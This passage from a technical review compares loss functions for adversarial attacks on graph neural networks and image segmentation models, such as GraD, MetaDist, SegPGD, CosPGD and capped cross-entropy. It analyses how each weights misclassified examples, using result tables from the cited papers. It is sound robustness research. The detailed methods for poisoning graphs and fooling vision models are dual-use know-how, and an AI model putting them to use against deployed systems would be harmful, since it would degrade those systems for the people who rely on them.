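Han and colleagues set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for positive and negative margins, so that correctly classified nodes can count for more than errors with margins of the same size. On Cora and Citeseer, $\beta$ is 1 on both sides, while $\alpha$ is 4.5 for correct nodes and 1 for errors. The attacker recomputes the margins as the attack proceeds, which adds almost no time. An attack on Cora took 104 seconds with these weights and 107 with plain cross-entropy. With certified weights it took more than 23 hours, even though they recomputed the certified sizes only at every twentieth flip.

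Their experiment is better controlled than the comparison between GraD and Meta-Self, because they put each set of weights into the same attack. The accuracies below are for a GCN poisoned by Meta-Self with cross-entropy:

| Weights | Cora, 5% | Cora, 10% | Citeseer, 5% | Citeseer, 10% | Polblogs, 5% | Polblogs, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 67.0% | 71.5% | 66.2% | 77.2% | 69.7% |
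| Certified robustness | 75.8% | 68.5% | 65.3% | 56.9% | 78.7% | 70.4% |
| Margin | 67.0% | 56.3% | 62.6% | 53.2% | 76.6% | 69.4% |

On Cora, certified weights, which only discourage flips on robust nodes, had almost no effect. Margin weights, which also discourage flips on misclassified nodes, lowered accuracy by about ten points. On Citeseer, certified weights alone produced most of the gain. Whether an attack wastes more flips on robust nodes or on misclassified ones therefore seems to depend on the graph. The comparison somewhat favours margin weights, because Han and colleagues tuned their own attack for strength but took the settings for certified weights from the earlier paper.

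The margin weights barely helped on Polblogs, and the parameters that the search selected may explain why. There, $\alpha$ is 1 for both correct and misclassified nodes, while $\beta$ is 0.5 for correct nodes but only 0.1 for misclassified ones. A misclassified node with a margin of $-2$ therefore has a multiplier of 0.67, compared with 0.14 for a correct node with a margin of 2. In the three-example case, which has two classes like Polblogs, the total weight at the logits is then 0.56 for the example at 0.1 and 0.44 for the one at 0.55, if the multiplier is treated as a constant when differentiating. The attacker still starts with the example that is already misclassified, as under plain cross-entropy.

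A search for the strongest attack thus chose a setting that still rewards the attacker for nodes that are already misclassified. Apparently, an attacker gains little by avoiding those nodes on Polblogs. Results with the Carlini-Wagner loss also suggest this. In Meta-Self with a 5% budget, it beat cross-entropy by 3.8 points on Cora and 7.1 on Citeseer, but did 6.5 points worse on Polblogs. Zhang and colleagues found that causing an error takes far more flips on Polblogs than on the citation graphs, so an attacker may need to keep targeting a node after its prediction changes to stop retraining from reversing the change. No one has tested this directly.

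Han and colleagues also applied their weights to the Carlini-Wagner loss. Accuracy on Cora with a 5% budget fell from 72.8% to 69.7%, but on Citeseer with a 10% budget it rose from 52.2% to 53.3%. They reused the parameters from cross-entropy, which may not suit the Carlini-Wagner loss.

### Choosing the targets in advance

An attacker can also decide at the start which nodes to attack and leave the others out of the loss. Zhu, Chen and colleagues do this with three filters in *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack* (2023). Their method is designed for evasion, but the attacker has to guess the labels, as in poisoning.

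The first filter removes nodes that the model has probably misclassified. The attacker cannot check this, but uncertain predictions are more likely to be wrong, so the filter drops nodes whose two highest logits are close together. The second filter drops nodes with many neighbours, and the third drops nodes with large margins. This leaves low-degree nodes that the model classifies with moderate confidence. The attacker then greedily flips edges around these nodes, using the sum of the tanh margin loss and masked cross-entropy as its loss.

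This answer differs from the nearness condition in Definition 1 of Geisler and colleagues, which puts the nodes closest to the boundary first. The condition assumes the attacker knows which side of the boundary a node is on. If the labels are guesses, the nodes closest to the boundary are the easiest to flip but also the most likely to be already misclassified.

Zhu and colleagues removed the filters one at a time. With 5% of the edges changed, a GCN had the following accuracy:

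| Targets | Cora | Citeseer | CoraML | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random nodes | 70.0% | 63.4% | 67.4% | 44.6% |
| No filter for likely errors | 68.8% | 62.3% | 64.2% | 31.0% |
| No degree filter | 67.6% | 63.4% | 63.9% | 33.0% |
| No margin filter | 68.3% | 61.6% | 63.8% | 30.7% |
| All three filters | 66.3% | 61.1% | 62.6% | 30.0% |

The filter for likely errors improves the attack by 1.0 to 2.6 points, even though the loss already gives little or no weight to nodes whose prediction differs from the guessed label. The gain presumably comes from nodes that were misclassified from the start but that the attacker would otherwise have counted as correct. Deliberately choosing robust nodes was far less effective than choosing at random and left accuracy on Cora at 75.5%.

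The selected nodes were also easy to flip. Of the 276 targets on Cora, 229 changed class after the attacker added one false neighbour, and the other 47 changed after two. On Pubmed, 74 of the 692 targets needed more than two.

To test poisoning, Zhu and colleagues trained new models on the graphs they had already altered for evasion. A new GCN reached 65.9% accuracy on Cora, almost the same as the 66.3% that the model trained on the clean graph reached under the evasion attack. The greedy block attack of Geisler and colleagues, transferred in the same way, reduced accuracy to 68.6%. So an attacker can do a good deal of damage without differentiating through training. It is unclear how this compares with a true poisoning attack, since the baselines did not include GraD or Meta-Self with retraining.

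### MetaDist and the reverse divergence

Peng and Xu's attack, MetaDist, addresses both the guessed labels and the loss. It uses two substitute models. A "teacher" trained on the clean graph gives each node a probability for every class instead of a single guessed label, and a "student" trains on the altered graph. The attacker looks for flips that make the student's predictions differ as much as possible from the teacher's.

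The usual measure of this difference is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a node to which the teacher gives probabilities $P$ and the student $Q$, there are two versions, depending on which distribution supplies the averaging weights:

$$D(P\|Q) = \sum_c P_c \log\frac{P_c}{Q_c} \qquad\qquad D(Q\|P) = \sum_c Q_c \log\frac{Q_c}{P_c}$$

The first version, ordinary KL, has a gradient proportional to the gap between the two sets of probabilities. This gap is largest when the teacher is confident and the student is confidently wrong, so ordinary KL gives more weight to existing errors, much as cross-entropy does. MetaDist uses the second version, reverse KL, whose gradient fades when the student is very confident of any class.

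MetaDist also updates the teacher. A fixed teacher becomes less useful as the graph changes, but one retrained on the altered graph would be identical to the student, and the divergence would vanish. Peng and Xu therefore update the teacher by one step after each flip, using the student's last training gradient.

With a 5% budget, MetaDist was the strongest attack on all four graphs, against both a GCN and a GAT. The lead over the next best attack ranged from 6 points or more on Polblogs to 0.04 on Cora-ML with a GAT, which is far less than the variation between runs. The ablations, with a GCN as the victim, are more useful for judging the loss:

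| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDist | 67.2% | 57.6% | 68.1% | 73.8% |
| Ordinary KL in place of reverse KL | 75.0% | 67.4% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Teacher never updated | 68.4% | 61.5% | 72.4% | 76.3% |
| GraD | 69.5% | 60.5% | 74.4% | 79.9% |

The first two rows use the same models, labels and search and differ only in the direction of the divergence, yet their accuracy differs by 5 to 10 points. This is some of the best evidence that the choice of loss matters in poisoning.

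The table is much weaker evidence that reverse KL is better than GraD's loss, because Peng and Xu did not run MetaDist with GraD's loss. The closest comparison is between the last two rows, where neither attack updates its labels. Reverse KL is ahead by 1.1 points on Cora, 2.0 on Polblogs and 3.6 on Cora-ML, but behind by 1.0 on Citeseer. The two attacks also differ in their code and in whether their labels are single classes or probabilities.

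### Gradient size and the pull on errors

Peng and Xu give two reasons why reverse KL should beat GraD. One is that reverse KL has larger gradients, more than ten times as large for uncertain nodes on Cora, which they say improves the signal-to-noise ratio and helps the attacker choose the best edge. But scaling every gradient equally does not change which edge a greedy attacker flips, and any noise in the gradients grows by the same factor. A larger scale could matter for PGD, where it acts like a larger step, but MetaDist flips one edge at a time.

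The loss can change the ranking only by changing the weights of nodes relative to one another. With two classes, and $q$ and $p$ for the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the teacher's preferred class, differentiating reverse KL gives the weight

$$q(1-q)\,\left|\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}\right|$$

This is GraD's weight multiplied by the gap between the two models' logit margins. The gap is larger where the teacher is more confident. At $q = 0.5$, the weight is 1.15 if the teacher is at 0.99 but only 0.21 if the teacher is at 0.7. The loss therefore gives less weight to nodes whose guessed label is doubtful. This could be an advantage over GraD, which treats every guess as certain.

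The other reason that Peng and Xu give is that reverse KL concentrates the attack on uncertain nodes and suppresses the gradient at both ends. The formula bears this out only in part. With the teacher at 0.99, the weight is about 0.22 at $q = 0.9$ and 0.61 at $q = 0.1$. These figures do not appear in their paper but follow directly from the formula. The same calculation gives the following weights for the three examples, scaled so that the one at 0.55 counts as 1:

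| Loss | $p=0.90$ | $p=0.55$ | $p=0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.22 | 1 | 2.00 |
| GraD | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Margin weights, Cora settings | 0.002 | 1 | 0.004 |
| Margin weights, Polblogs settings | 0.02 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Ordinary KL, teacher at 0.99 | 0.20 | 1 | 2.02 |
| Reverse KL, teacher at 0.99 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.56 |

Unlike ordinary KL and cross-entropy, reverse KL gives the most weight to the uncertain example. But it still gives a confident error almost three times the weight of an equally confident correct prediction. A greedy attacker would push the example at 0.55 three times and then move to the one at 0.1, which is already misclassified, so four pushes would create one new error.

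The formula also implies that the attack starts weakly. Before the first flip, the teacher and student have trained on the same graph and nearly agree, so every weight is close to zero. Where the student is more confident than the teacher, the attacker can even increase the divergence by making the student more confident still. MetaDist evidently gets past this stage, but Peng and Xu do not discuss it.

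Continuing to attack nodes that are already misclassified may be useful in poisoning. In evasion, an attacker with full access to the model knows exactly when a prediction has changed, but a poisoned graph has to work on a victim model that the attacker has never seen. A node that the substitute model barely misclassifies may be classified correctly by the victim. Peng and Xu found that the errors GraD caused mostly had a confidence between 0.4 and 0.7, while many of MetaDist's were close to 1. They argue that confident errors are harder for a defence to undo. On Polblogs, ProGNN, a defended model that tries to repair the graph during training, kept 92.2% accuracy against GraD and 85.6% against MetaDist. On Cora the gap was only 1.3 points. MetaDist was also the stronger attack on undefended models, so these figures do not separate the effect of more confident errors from the effect of more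 errors.

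## One image perturbation, many predictions

In semantic segmentation, the attacker may change every colour value in the image by up to a fixed amount $\epsilon$. Changing one value doesn't reduce how much the others can change, whereas each edge flip in a graph uses up part of a shared budget. Attacks on different pixels' predictions can therefore conflict only over the direction in which to move each colour value.

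### How wrong pixels steer the perturbation

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, work with images of up to 512 × 512 pixels, so one perturbation has to flip about 262,000 labels. They blame the weakness of earlier attacks on cross-entropy, which weights pixels just as it weights the nodes of a graph. For a single colour value $x_j$, the gradient is

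$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\sum_a \mathrm{CE}_a = -\sum_a (1-p_a)\,\frac{\partial \ell_a}{\partial x_j}$$

Here $a$ runs over the labelled pixels and $\ell_a$ is the log-odds of the true class at pixel $a$. PGD uses only the sign of this sum, so it moves $x_j$ by a full step even when the sum is close to zero.

Suppose $x_j$ affects the predictions at two pixels. Raising it by one unit lowers the true label's log-odds by 1 at a correctly classified pixel with $p = 0.55$, and raises them by 0.6 at a misclassified pixel with $p = 0.1$. The two terms in the loss gradient are $0.45 \times 1 = 0.45$ and $-0.9 \times 0.6 = -0.54$. Their sum is negative, so PGD lowers $x_j$, which reduces the true label's log-odds at the misclassified pixel but raises them at the correct one. A wasted step on an image can therefore move correct labels further from the boundary, whereas a wasted edge flip usually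 leaves the other nodes unchanged.

When a colour value affects only misclassified pixels, following their gradients does no harm. But segmentation networks label each pixel using a wide area around it, so most colour values affect many labels.

The attacker also has a limited number of steps. *SegPGD* tracks the loss during attacks and finds that misclassified pixels contribute most of it. Progress on the correctly classified pixels therefore has to build up slowly over many steps. *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) says this made early attacks so weak that researchers came to believe segmentation models were inherently more robust than image classifiers.

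### Dropping wrong pixels, then bringing them back

An early attack already left misclassified pixels out. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, called it Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). It works as follows:

1. Pick a random wrong class for each pixel as its target.
2. Find the pixels that the model still labels correctly. These form the active set.
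3. For the active set only, add up the target class's logit minus the true class's logit, and compute the gradient.
4. Change the image along this gradient and return to step 2.

The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* gives a limit of 200 rounds for segmentation. Because the loss uses raw logits, each correctly classified pixel has a weight of 1 and each misclassified pixel has a weight of 0, as with the Carlini-Wagner loss on graphs.

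*SegPGD* keeps cross-entropy but splits it into the correct pixels $P^T$ and the wrong pixels $P^F$:

$$L = \frac{1-\lambda}{HW}\sum_{j\in P^T}\mathrm{CE}_j + \frac{\lambda}{HW}\sum_{k\in P^F}\mathrm{CE}_k, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

At the first of $T$ steps, $\lambda$ is 0 and only correctly classified pixels count toward the loss. By the last step, $\lambda$ is almost ½, so the loss weights correctly classified and misclassified pixels nearly equally, which is close to plain cross-entropy.

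The attack gives the wrong pixels their weight back because many of them would become correct again if it ignored them throughout. This happens for a different reason than on graphs, where the projection keeps lowering the values of flips that get no gradient. In an image, the projection only clips each colour value to its allowed range, so a perturbation stays in place until another gradient moves it. Later steps, aimed at the remaining correct pixels, change the perturbation and make some of the flipped labels correct again. Late in the attack most labels are wrong, so the attacker could lose more by ignoring them than it could gain from the few correct ones. In *SegPGD*'s tests, the linear schedule worked better than a constant $\lambda$ of 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and about as well as two other rising schedules.

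The schedule is less protective than it seems, because cross-entropy still weights the pixels within each group. A wrong pixel with $p = 0.1$ outweighs a correct one with $p = 0.9$ once $0.9\lambda$ exceeds $0.1(1-\lambda)$, which happens a fifth of the way through the attack. It outweighs a correct pixel with $p = 0.55$ after two thirds of the steps. Because $\lambda$ stays below ½, SegPGD never scales the wrong pixels' loss above that of the correct ones, and any extra influence the wrong pixels have comes from cross-entropy itself. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a robustness benchmark, incorrectly describes SegPGD as doing this scaling late in the attack.

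### Smoother weights

Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, object to SegPGD's abrupt split. At the start of the attack, a pixel that crosses the boundary goes from full weight to none, even if its probabilities have hardly moved. They multiply each pixel's cross-entropy by the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, written as a vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere:

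$$w = \frac{p}{\sqrt{\sum_k p_k^2}}$$

This factor is close to 1 when the model is confidently right and close to 0 when it is confidently wrong. With two classes, the total weight at the true logit is $p(1-p)/\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}$, which is the same for $p$ and $1-p$. CosPGD therefore favours pixels near the decision boundary on either side, although Agnihotri and colleagues say that the factor directs the attack at correctly predicted pixels. This makes CosPGD almost the same as GraD, the poisoning attack that lowers the sum of the raw probabilities.

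As in GraD, the attacker has to treat the cosine factor as a constant when differentiating. Otherwise, the product of cosine and cross-entropy would peak near $p = 0.4$ in the two-class case, and the attack would move badly misclassified pixels back towards the boundary.

Agnihotri and colleagues tested stability by measuring how much the gradient changed between consecutive steps of 100-step attacks on DeepLabV3, a segmentation network. The change was large under PGD, grew steadily under SegPGD and stayed level under CosPGD, which also reversed the gradient's direction least often. They attribute SegPGD's instability to its hard split between correctly and incorrectly classified pixels. But the jump in a pixel's factor at the boundary is $1-2\lambda$, which is almost zero by the end of the attack, when the measured change is greatest. A simpler explanation is that SegPGD turns into plain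 PGD as $\lambda$ rises and becomes unstable for the same reason PGD is.

Croce and colleagues propose three losses, including masked cross-entropy with the same mask as on graphs. They optimise it with APGD, a version of PGD that shortens its steps when the loss stops improving. Since flipping a pixel's prediction can lower the masked loss, they apply the mask only when they compute the gradient, and judge progress by the unmasked loss.

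Their balanced version aims at a different measure of damage. Researchers usually score segmentation by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, this takes the pixels that the model correctly assigns to the class and divides them by all the pixels that either belong to it or receive its label, then averages the result over classes. A pixel of a rare class therefore matters more than a pixel of sky or road. The exact score depends on all test images at once, which rules out attacking it one image at a time. Croce and colleagues use an upper bound instead. If $\mathrm{TP}_s$ is the number of correctly labelled pixels of class $s$ and $N_s$ the number of pixels that truly belong to it, then

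$$\mathrm{IoU}_s = \frac{\mathrm{TP}_s}{\mathrm{TP}_s+\mathrm{FP}_s+\mathrm{FN}_s} \le \frac{\mathrm{TP}_s}{N_s}$$

The attacker can lower this bound by dividing each pixel's masked cross-entropy by the size of its class in the training set, as Croce and colleagues do. Against one of their robust models at $\epsilon = 12/255$ (a change of up to 12 on the usual colour scale of 0 to 255), this balancing lowered mIoU from 10.3% to 6.7%. It also raised accuracy from 31.5% to 36.9%, so the attack became weaker by that measure.

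The last of the three losses is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Unlike cross-entropy it has an upper limit, and its gradient vanishes as $p$ approaches 0. The gradient formula of Croce and colleagues gives the true logit the weight

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\log\frac{1+p}{p}$$

They say that this loss gives less weight to misclassified pixels without a mask, but it does so only for extreme errors. The weight peaks near $p = 0.32$, where a pixel is already misclassified if there are two classes. A pixel at $p = 0.1$ still has 84% of the weight of one at $p = 0.55$, while a pixel at $p = 0.01$ has 18%.

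Matyasko and colleagues place several of these choices on one scale. Their Tsallis cross-entropy has an adjustable parameter $q$:

$$\mathcal{L}_q = \frac{1-p^{1-q}}{1-q}$$

The Tsallis cross-entropy has weight $p^{1-q}(1-p)$ at the true logit, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the true class. The loss approaches ordinary cross-entropy as $q$ approaches 1, and at $q = 0$ it equals $1-p$, which is GraD's loss. Lowering $q$ moves the weight's peak, at $p = (1-q)/(2-q)$, to more confident pixels. TsallisPGD raises $q$ evenly from −2 to 1, which moves the peak from $p = 0.75$ down towards 0.

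Applied to the three examples, with two classes and the weight at 0.55 set to 1, the attacks compare as follows:

| Attack | $p=0.90$ | $p=0.55$ | $p=0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.22 | 1 | 2.00 |
| DAG | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SegPGD, first step | 0.22 | 1 | 0 |
| SegPGD, halfway | 0.22 | 1 | 0.67 |
| SegPGD, last of 100 steps | 0.22 | 1 | 1.96 |
| CosPGD | 0.29 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.22 | 1 | 0 |
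| Jensen-Shannon | 0.26 | 1 | 0.84 |
| TsallisPGD, first step | 0.97 | 1 | 0.01 |

### The losses under one optimiser

The papers that introduced these attacks don't rank them reliably. Agnihotri and colleagues report that, after 100 steps, PGD reduced DeepLabV3's mIoU on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, to 6.79%, SegPGD to 2.69% and CosPGD to almost zero. Croce and colleagues found CosPGD weaker than SegPGD in every accuracy comparison they ran, but they optimised both attacks using plain PGD with a fixed step size and used a better optimiser for their own losses.

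That optimiser combines APGD with a shrinking radius. The attack runs the first 30% of its steps with twice the allowed perturbation, the next 30% with 1.5 times, and the remaining 40% with the true limit. Croce and colleagues introduced this schedule because attacks tended to get stuck at the true limit, whichever loss they used.

Matyasko and colleagues ran all the losses with this optimiser, for 300 steps from a single random start. The table shows how accurate some of their models remained under attack. PSPNet and UPerNet are segmentation networks, Cityscapes contains street scenes, and ADE20K contains indoor and outdoor scenes with 150 object classes.

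| Model and $\epsilon$ | No attack | Cross-entropy | SegPGD | CosPGD | Jensen-Shannon | Masked | TsallisPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, ordinary PSPNet, 0.25/255 | 95.3% | 22.1% | 14.1% | 7.9% | 9.0% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| VOC, ordinary PSPNet, 0.5/255 | 91.9% | 23.1% | 8.3% | 5.6% | 7.7% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| VOC, robust UPerNet, 4/255 | 92.7% | 89.0% | 88.7% | 88.8% | 88.7% | 89.2% | 88.7% |
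| VOC, robust UPerNet, 8/255 | 92.7% | 77.2% | 73.0% | 73.1% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 72.8% |
| VOC, robust UPerNet, 12/255 | 92.7% | 53.1% | 35.9% | 34.6% | 38.4% | 31.5% | 30.7% |
| ADE20K, robust UPerNet, 4/255 | 70.5% | 57.5% | 55.9% | 55.9% | 55.9% | 57.0% | 55.8% |
| ADE20K, robust UPerNet, 8/255 | 70.5% | 35.2% | 28.4% | 27.6% | 28.4% | 28.5% | 27.5% |
| ADE20K, robust UPerNet, 12/255 | 70.5% | 13.2% | 5.3% | 3.9% | 4.8% | 3.4% | 3.4% |

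Cross-entropy was the weakest loss in 20 of the 21 settings tested. Since only the loss changed, this is strong evidence that the loss is at fault. Cross-entropy also remained far behind after 300 steps, so slowness alone doesn't explain the problem.

The optimiser matters as well. On the robust VOC model at 12/255, CosPGD left 56.6% accuracy in the tests by Croce and colleagues and 34.6% here, while masked cross-entropy left 31.5% in both. The 22-point difference for CosPGD is as large as the gap between cross-entropy and the best loss. When both losses use the same optimiser, CosPGD beats the Jensen-Shannon loss in most settings, which reverses the earlier result.

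On the robust models, cross-entropy falls further behind the best loss as the perturbation grows. On VOC, the gap is 0.3 points at 4/255, 4.4 at 8/255 and 22.4 at 12/255. On graphs, the relative advantage of a better loss was largest at small budgets, probably because an attack can spend all of a small budget on nodes that were misclassified from the start. An image attack can't use up its budget this way. Misclassified pixels can still skew the perturbation, but this model mislabels only 7% of pixels before the attack, too few to skew it much. The effect becomes strong once the attack itself has caused many errors.

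Masked cross-entropy is the best or nearly the best loss at large radii, but it is weak at 4/255, where it does worse than plain cross-entropy on VOC. Croce and colleagues had noticed the same pattern. They suggested that a large perturbation pushes misclassified pixels so far past the decision boundary that they rarely come back, so the attacker can safely ignore them. A small perturbation leaves them just past the boundary, where they may become correct again if the loss leaves them out.

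Keeping $q$ fixed throughout the attack further isolates the effect of the weights. With GraD's loss ($q = 0$), the robust VOC model kept 34.2% accuracy at 12/255, compared with 52.4% under cross-entropy in the same experiment. On VOC and ADE20K, the best value of $q$ fell from 0.5 at the smallest radius to −1 at the largest. Larger perturbations can change the predictions for confident pixels, so giving those pixels more weight becomes useful, much as it did with large budgets on the arXiv graph.

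TsallisPGD has the best average rank, 1.38 for accuracy against 2.43 for masked cross-entropy, but its lead is often a few tenths of a point. Matyasko and colleagues also chose its schedule from six candidates using held-out images from the same datasets, while the other attacks got no such tuning. TsallisPGD is clearly better than cross-entropy but only slightly better than masking and CosPGD.

Different losses also succeed on different images. Croce and colleagues run their three losses separately and keep the most damaging result for each image, a procedure they call SEA. On the robust VOC model at 8/255, the Jensen-Shannon loss alone left 73.9% accuracy, the masked loss alone left 74.0%, and SEA left 71.7%. Raising the number of steps from 300 to 500 lowered accuracy by only about 0.1 points, so adding a second loss helped more than running the first for more steps.

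### Rewards that count the wrong changes

An attack can waste effort on already misclassified pixels even without cross-entropy. *SegPAR* (2026) describes an attack that uses only the predicted labels and may alter only a few pixels, so its budget is more like that of a graph attack. An agent chooses the changes and learns from a reward. The standard reward stays positive when a label changes from one wrong class to another, which achieves nothing, and even when a wrong label reverts to the original class, which undoes earlier progress. *SegPAR* therefore records whether each pixel's current label differs from its label before the attack. This distinguishes new successes from changes that only look like successes, as using accuracy did in the genetic search on graphs.

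### Models that only seemed robust

A weak attack makes a model look robust. The clearest case is DDC-AT, a form of adversarial training for segmentation from 2021 that the literature also calls DDCAT. Its PSPNet for VOC had an mIoU of 28.5% after 10 steps of PGD in the tests in *SegPGD*, but only 10.5% after 100. Those attacks allowed changes of 8/255. Croce and colleagues then lowered the limit to 2/255 and attacked a DDC-AT model again:

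| Attack on DDC-AT, VOC, 2/255 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| No attack | 92.8% |
| CosPGD, plain PGD | 7.1% |
| SegPGD, plain PGD | 3.9% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 1.2% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.5% |
| SEA | 0.2% |

At 8/255, accuracy under SEA was 0.0%. The training did have some effect against perturbations far smaller than those its designers tested. In experiments by Matyasko and colleagues, masked cross-entropy at 0.25/255 left the DDC-AT model with 67.0% accuracy and an ordinary PSPNet with 32.5%.

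A better attack loss might also help during training, where the engineer can afford only a few attack steps per batch. *SegPGD* tested this by training PSPNets on perturbed images from either PGD or SegPGD. The resulting mIoU under a 100-step PGD attack was:

| Attack used in training | VOC | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 3 steps | 13.9% | 4.0% |
| SegPGD, 3 steps | 14.5% | 13.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 17.0% | 22.8% |
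| SegPGD, 7 steps | 19.2% | 23.1% |

SegPGD produced the more robust model each time, but the gain exceeded 2.3 points only on Cityscapes with three steps. In that case, adding four steps to plain PGD helped twice as much as changing the loss. The evaluation used PGD with cross-entropy, so these figures probably overstate the robustness of all eight models.

Croce and colleagues tried their own losses in adversarial training and found no improvement over cross-entropy. They consider this unsurprising for the Jensen-Shannon loss, whose gradient vanishes on pixels the model confidently misclassifies. This helps an attacker, who no longer needs to change those predictions, but hinders training, which has to correct them. That explains why the loss is a poor choice for updating the model, but not why the losses failed to help when used to generate attacks during training, since cross-entropy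 could still be used for the updates.

A better starting point did help. Segmentation models usually contain a backbone, a network already trained to classify images. Croce and colleagues replaced the ordinary backbone with one that had already undergone adversarial training. With two attack steps and 50 passes through the VOC data, a UPerNet kept 2.6% accuracy at 4/255 with an ordinary backbone and 86.7% with a robust one. The ordinary backbone needed 300 passes to reach a similar level, 86.5%. With five attack steps and 50 passes, accuracy at 8/255 was 65.3% with the ordinary backbone and 71.7% with the robust one. All these models were trained against PGD with cross-entropy, so training with that loss can produce robust models even though it is a poor choice for testing them.

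*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) proposes EroSeg, a training attack that starts with correctly classified pixels of low confidence and then spreads to more stable ones. The idea is that a network uses context to correct isolated errors, so the attacker should first break up the context. EroSeg also uses a masked loss that gives foreground objects extra weight, because background pixels outnumber them. It attacks the easiest targets first, as Geisler and colleagues recommend for graphs, while TsallisPGD starts with confident pixels. The two attacks serve different purposes, and without a direct comparison it is unclear whether the order or the weighting matters more.

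### One perturbation for many photographs

With a universal perturbation, the competition is between photographs, since each colour value has to move the same way in all of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build such a perturbation without summing any losses:

1. Start with an empty perturbation $v$ and take the training images one at a time.
2. If adding $v$ already changes the model's label for the image, skip the image.
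3. Otherwise, find a small extra change that carries the perturbed image over the decision boundary. They use DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest such change.
4. Add this change to $v$ and project the result back inside the budget.
5. Repeat until $v$ changes the labels of a chosen share of the images.

*Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, notes that the algorithm makes several passes over the images to improve the perturbation. It needs more than one pass because an update for one image can undo the effect on another.

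Step 2 serves the same purpose as DAG's active set, since an image that the perturbation already fools doesn't affect the next update. But the method has no equivalent of the nearness condition. It works on whichever unfooled image comes next, even if that image needs a large change that undoes several earlier successes. Those successes are easy to lose because DeepFool stops just past the boundary.

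*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes work by Metzen and colleagues on universal perturbations for segmentation, such as one that removes pedestrians from road scenes. A single pattern has to work for every pixel of every image. According to Croce and colleagues, the attack by Metzen and colleagues ignored pixels that the model already assigned to the attacker's chosen class with enough confidence.

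### Capping the cross-entropy

Going through images one by one is slow, and Shafahi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, return to gradient steps on an average loss. They point out that cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a perturbation could in principle maximise the average by fooling a single image. Their remedy is to cap each image's loss at a value $\beta$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \min\big(\mathrm{CE}(x_i+\delta,\,y_i),\ \beta\big)$$

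*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) uses the same cap, called $\kappa$, to prevent what it describes as a "winner-takes-all" tendency. Suppose an attacker can apply one of two perturbations to a pair of images labeled by a two-class model. The first lowers the true class's probability to 0.001 on one image but leaves it at 0.9 on the other, for a total loss of $6.9 + 0.1 = 7.0$. The second lowers it to 0.2 on both, for a total of 3.2. An attacker maximizing cross-entropy would choose the first perturbation, even though it causes one error and the second causes two. Capping each image's loss at 2 changes the totals to 2.1 and 3.2, so the attacker would choose the second.

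The missing limit matters less to a gradient-based attack than this example suggests. With two classes, the weight $1-p$ is 1/2 at the boundary and never exceeds 1, so a confidently wrong image can contribute at most twice as much to the gradient as an equally sensitive image at the boundary. Confidently wrong images dominate the gradient only when there are many of them or when one is unusually sensitive to the perturbation.

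Capping cross-entropy works like a delayed mask. An image keeps its full weight until the probability of its correct class falls to $e^{-\beta}$, then drops out. With two classes and $\beta = \log 2$, this happens exactly at the decision boundary, and the gradient matches that of masked cross-entropy. A higher cap lets the attacker push an image past the boundary, which protects against reversals. But cross-entropy still gives misclassified images more weight until they reach the cap. In the three-example case with $\beta = 3$, a greedy attacker pushes the example at 0.1 once, which takes its loss past the cap, then uses the other three pushes on the example at 0.55. The four pushes create one new error, compared with none under plain cross-entropy and two under the mask.

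A later paper, *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020), looks for universal perturbations that push images towards a chosen class. In a comparison on five image classifiers, it reports that cross-entropy fools fewer images overall than losses built directly on logits. It gives a different explanation, that cross-entropy involves the logits of all the classes at once. But it also clamps the logits to balance the objective between images, which, like the cap, limits how much any one image can contribute.

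Shafahi and colleagues developed the capped loss for training. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the universal perturbation to raise the loss, then updates the model to lower it. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) uses a separate perturbation for each class instead of one for all classes. On CIFAR10, at 8/255, this raised accuracy under universal attack by 3 points over the original method, to only 0.1 points below the model's clean accuracy. Each perturbation's direction depends only on images of one class, so the training attack is probably stronger.

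*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* makes the number of images that share a perturbation adjustable. It divides a batch of $d$ images into $d/s$ groups of $s$, adds up the gradients within each group, and gives each group one perturbation. With 64 images and $s = 8$, there are eight perturbations, and each has to work on eight images. Setting $s = 64$ makes the whole batch share one perturbation, while $s = 1$ gives every image its own, so the images no longer compete.

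## Cross-entropy when each example has its own budget

When every image has its own perturbation, an attacker who keeps working on misclassified images wastes only computing time. Cross-entropy still has two faults that don't come from sharing a budget across images. If a model is very confident, the gradient can round to zero, so the attack has no gradient to follow. With three or more classes, the perturbation that maximises cross-entropy can leave the prediction correct even when another perturbation within the budget would change it.

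### When the gradient rounds to zero

For a confident, correct example, the weight $1-p$ is close to zero. With a separate budget, a small weight should do no harm, because PGD normally uses only the sign of the gradient. But limited numerical precision can round the weight to exactly zero, and a zero gradient has no sign.

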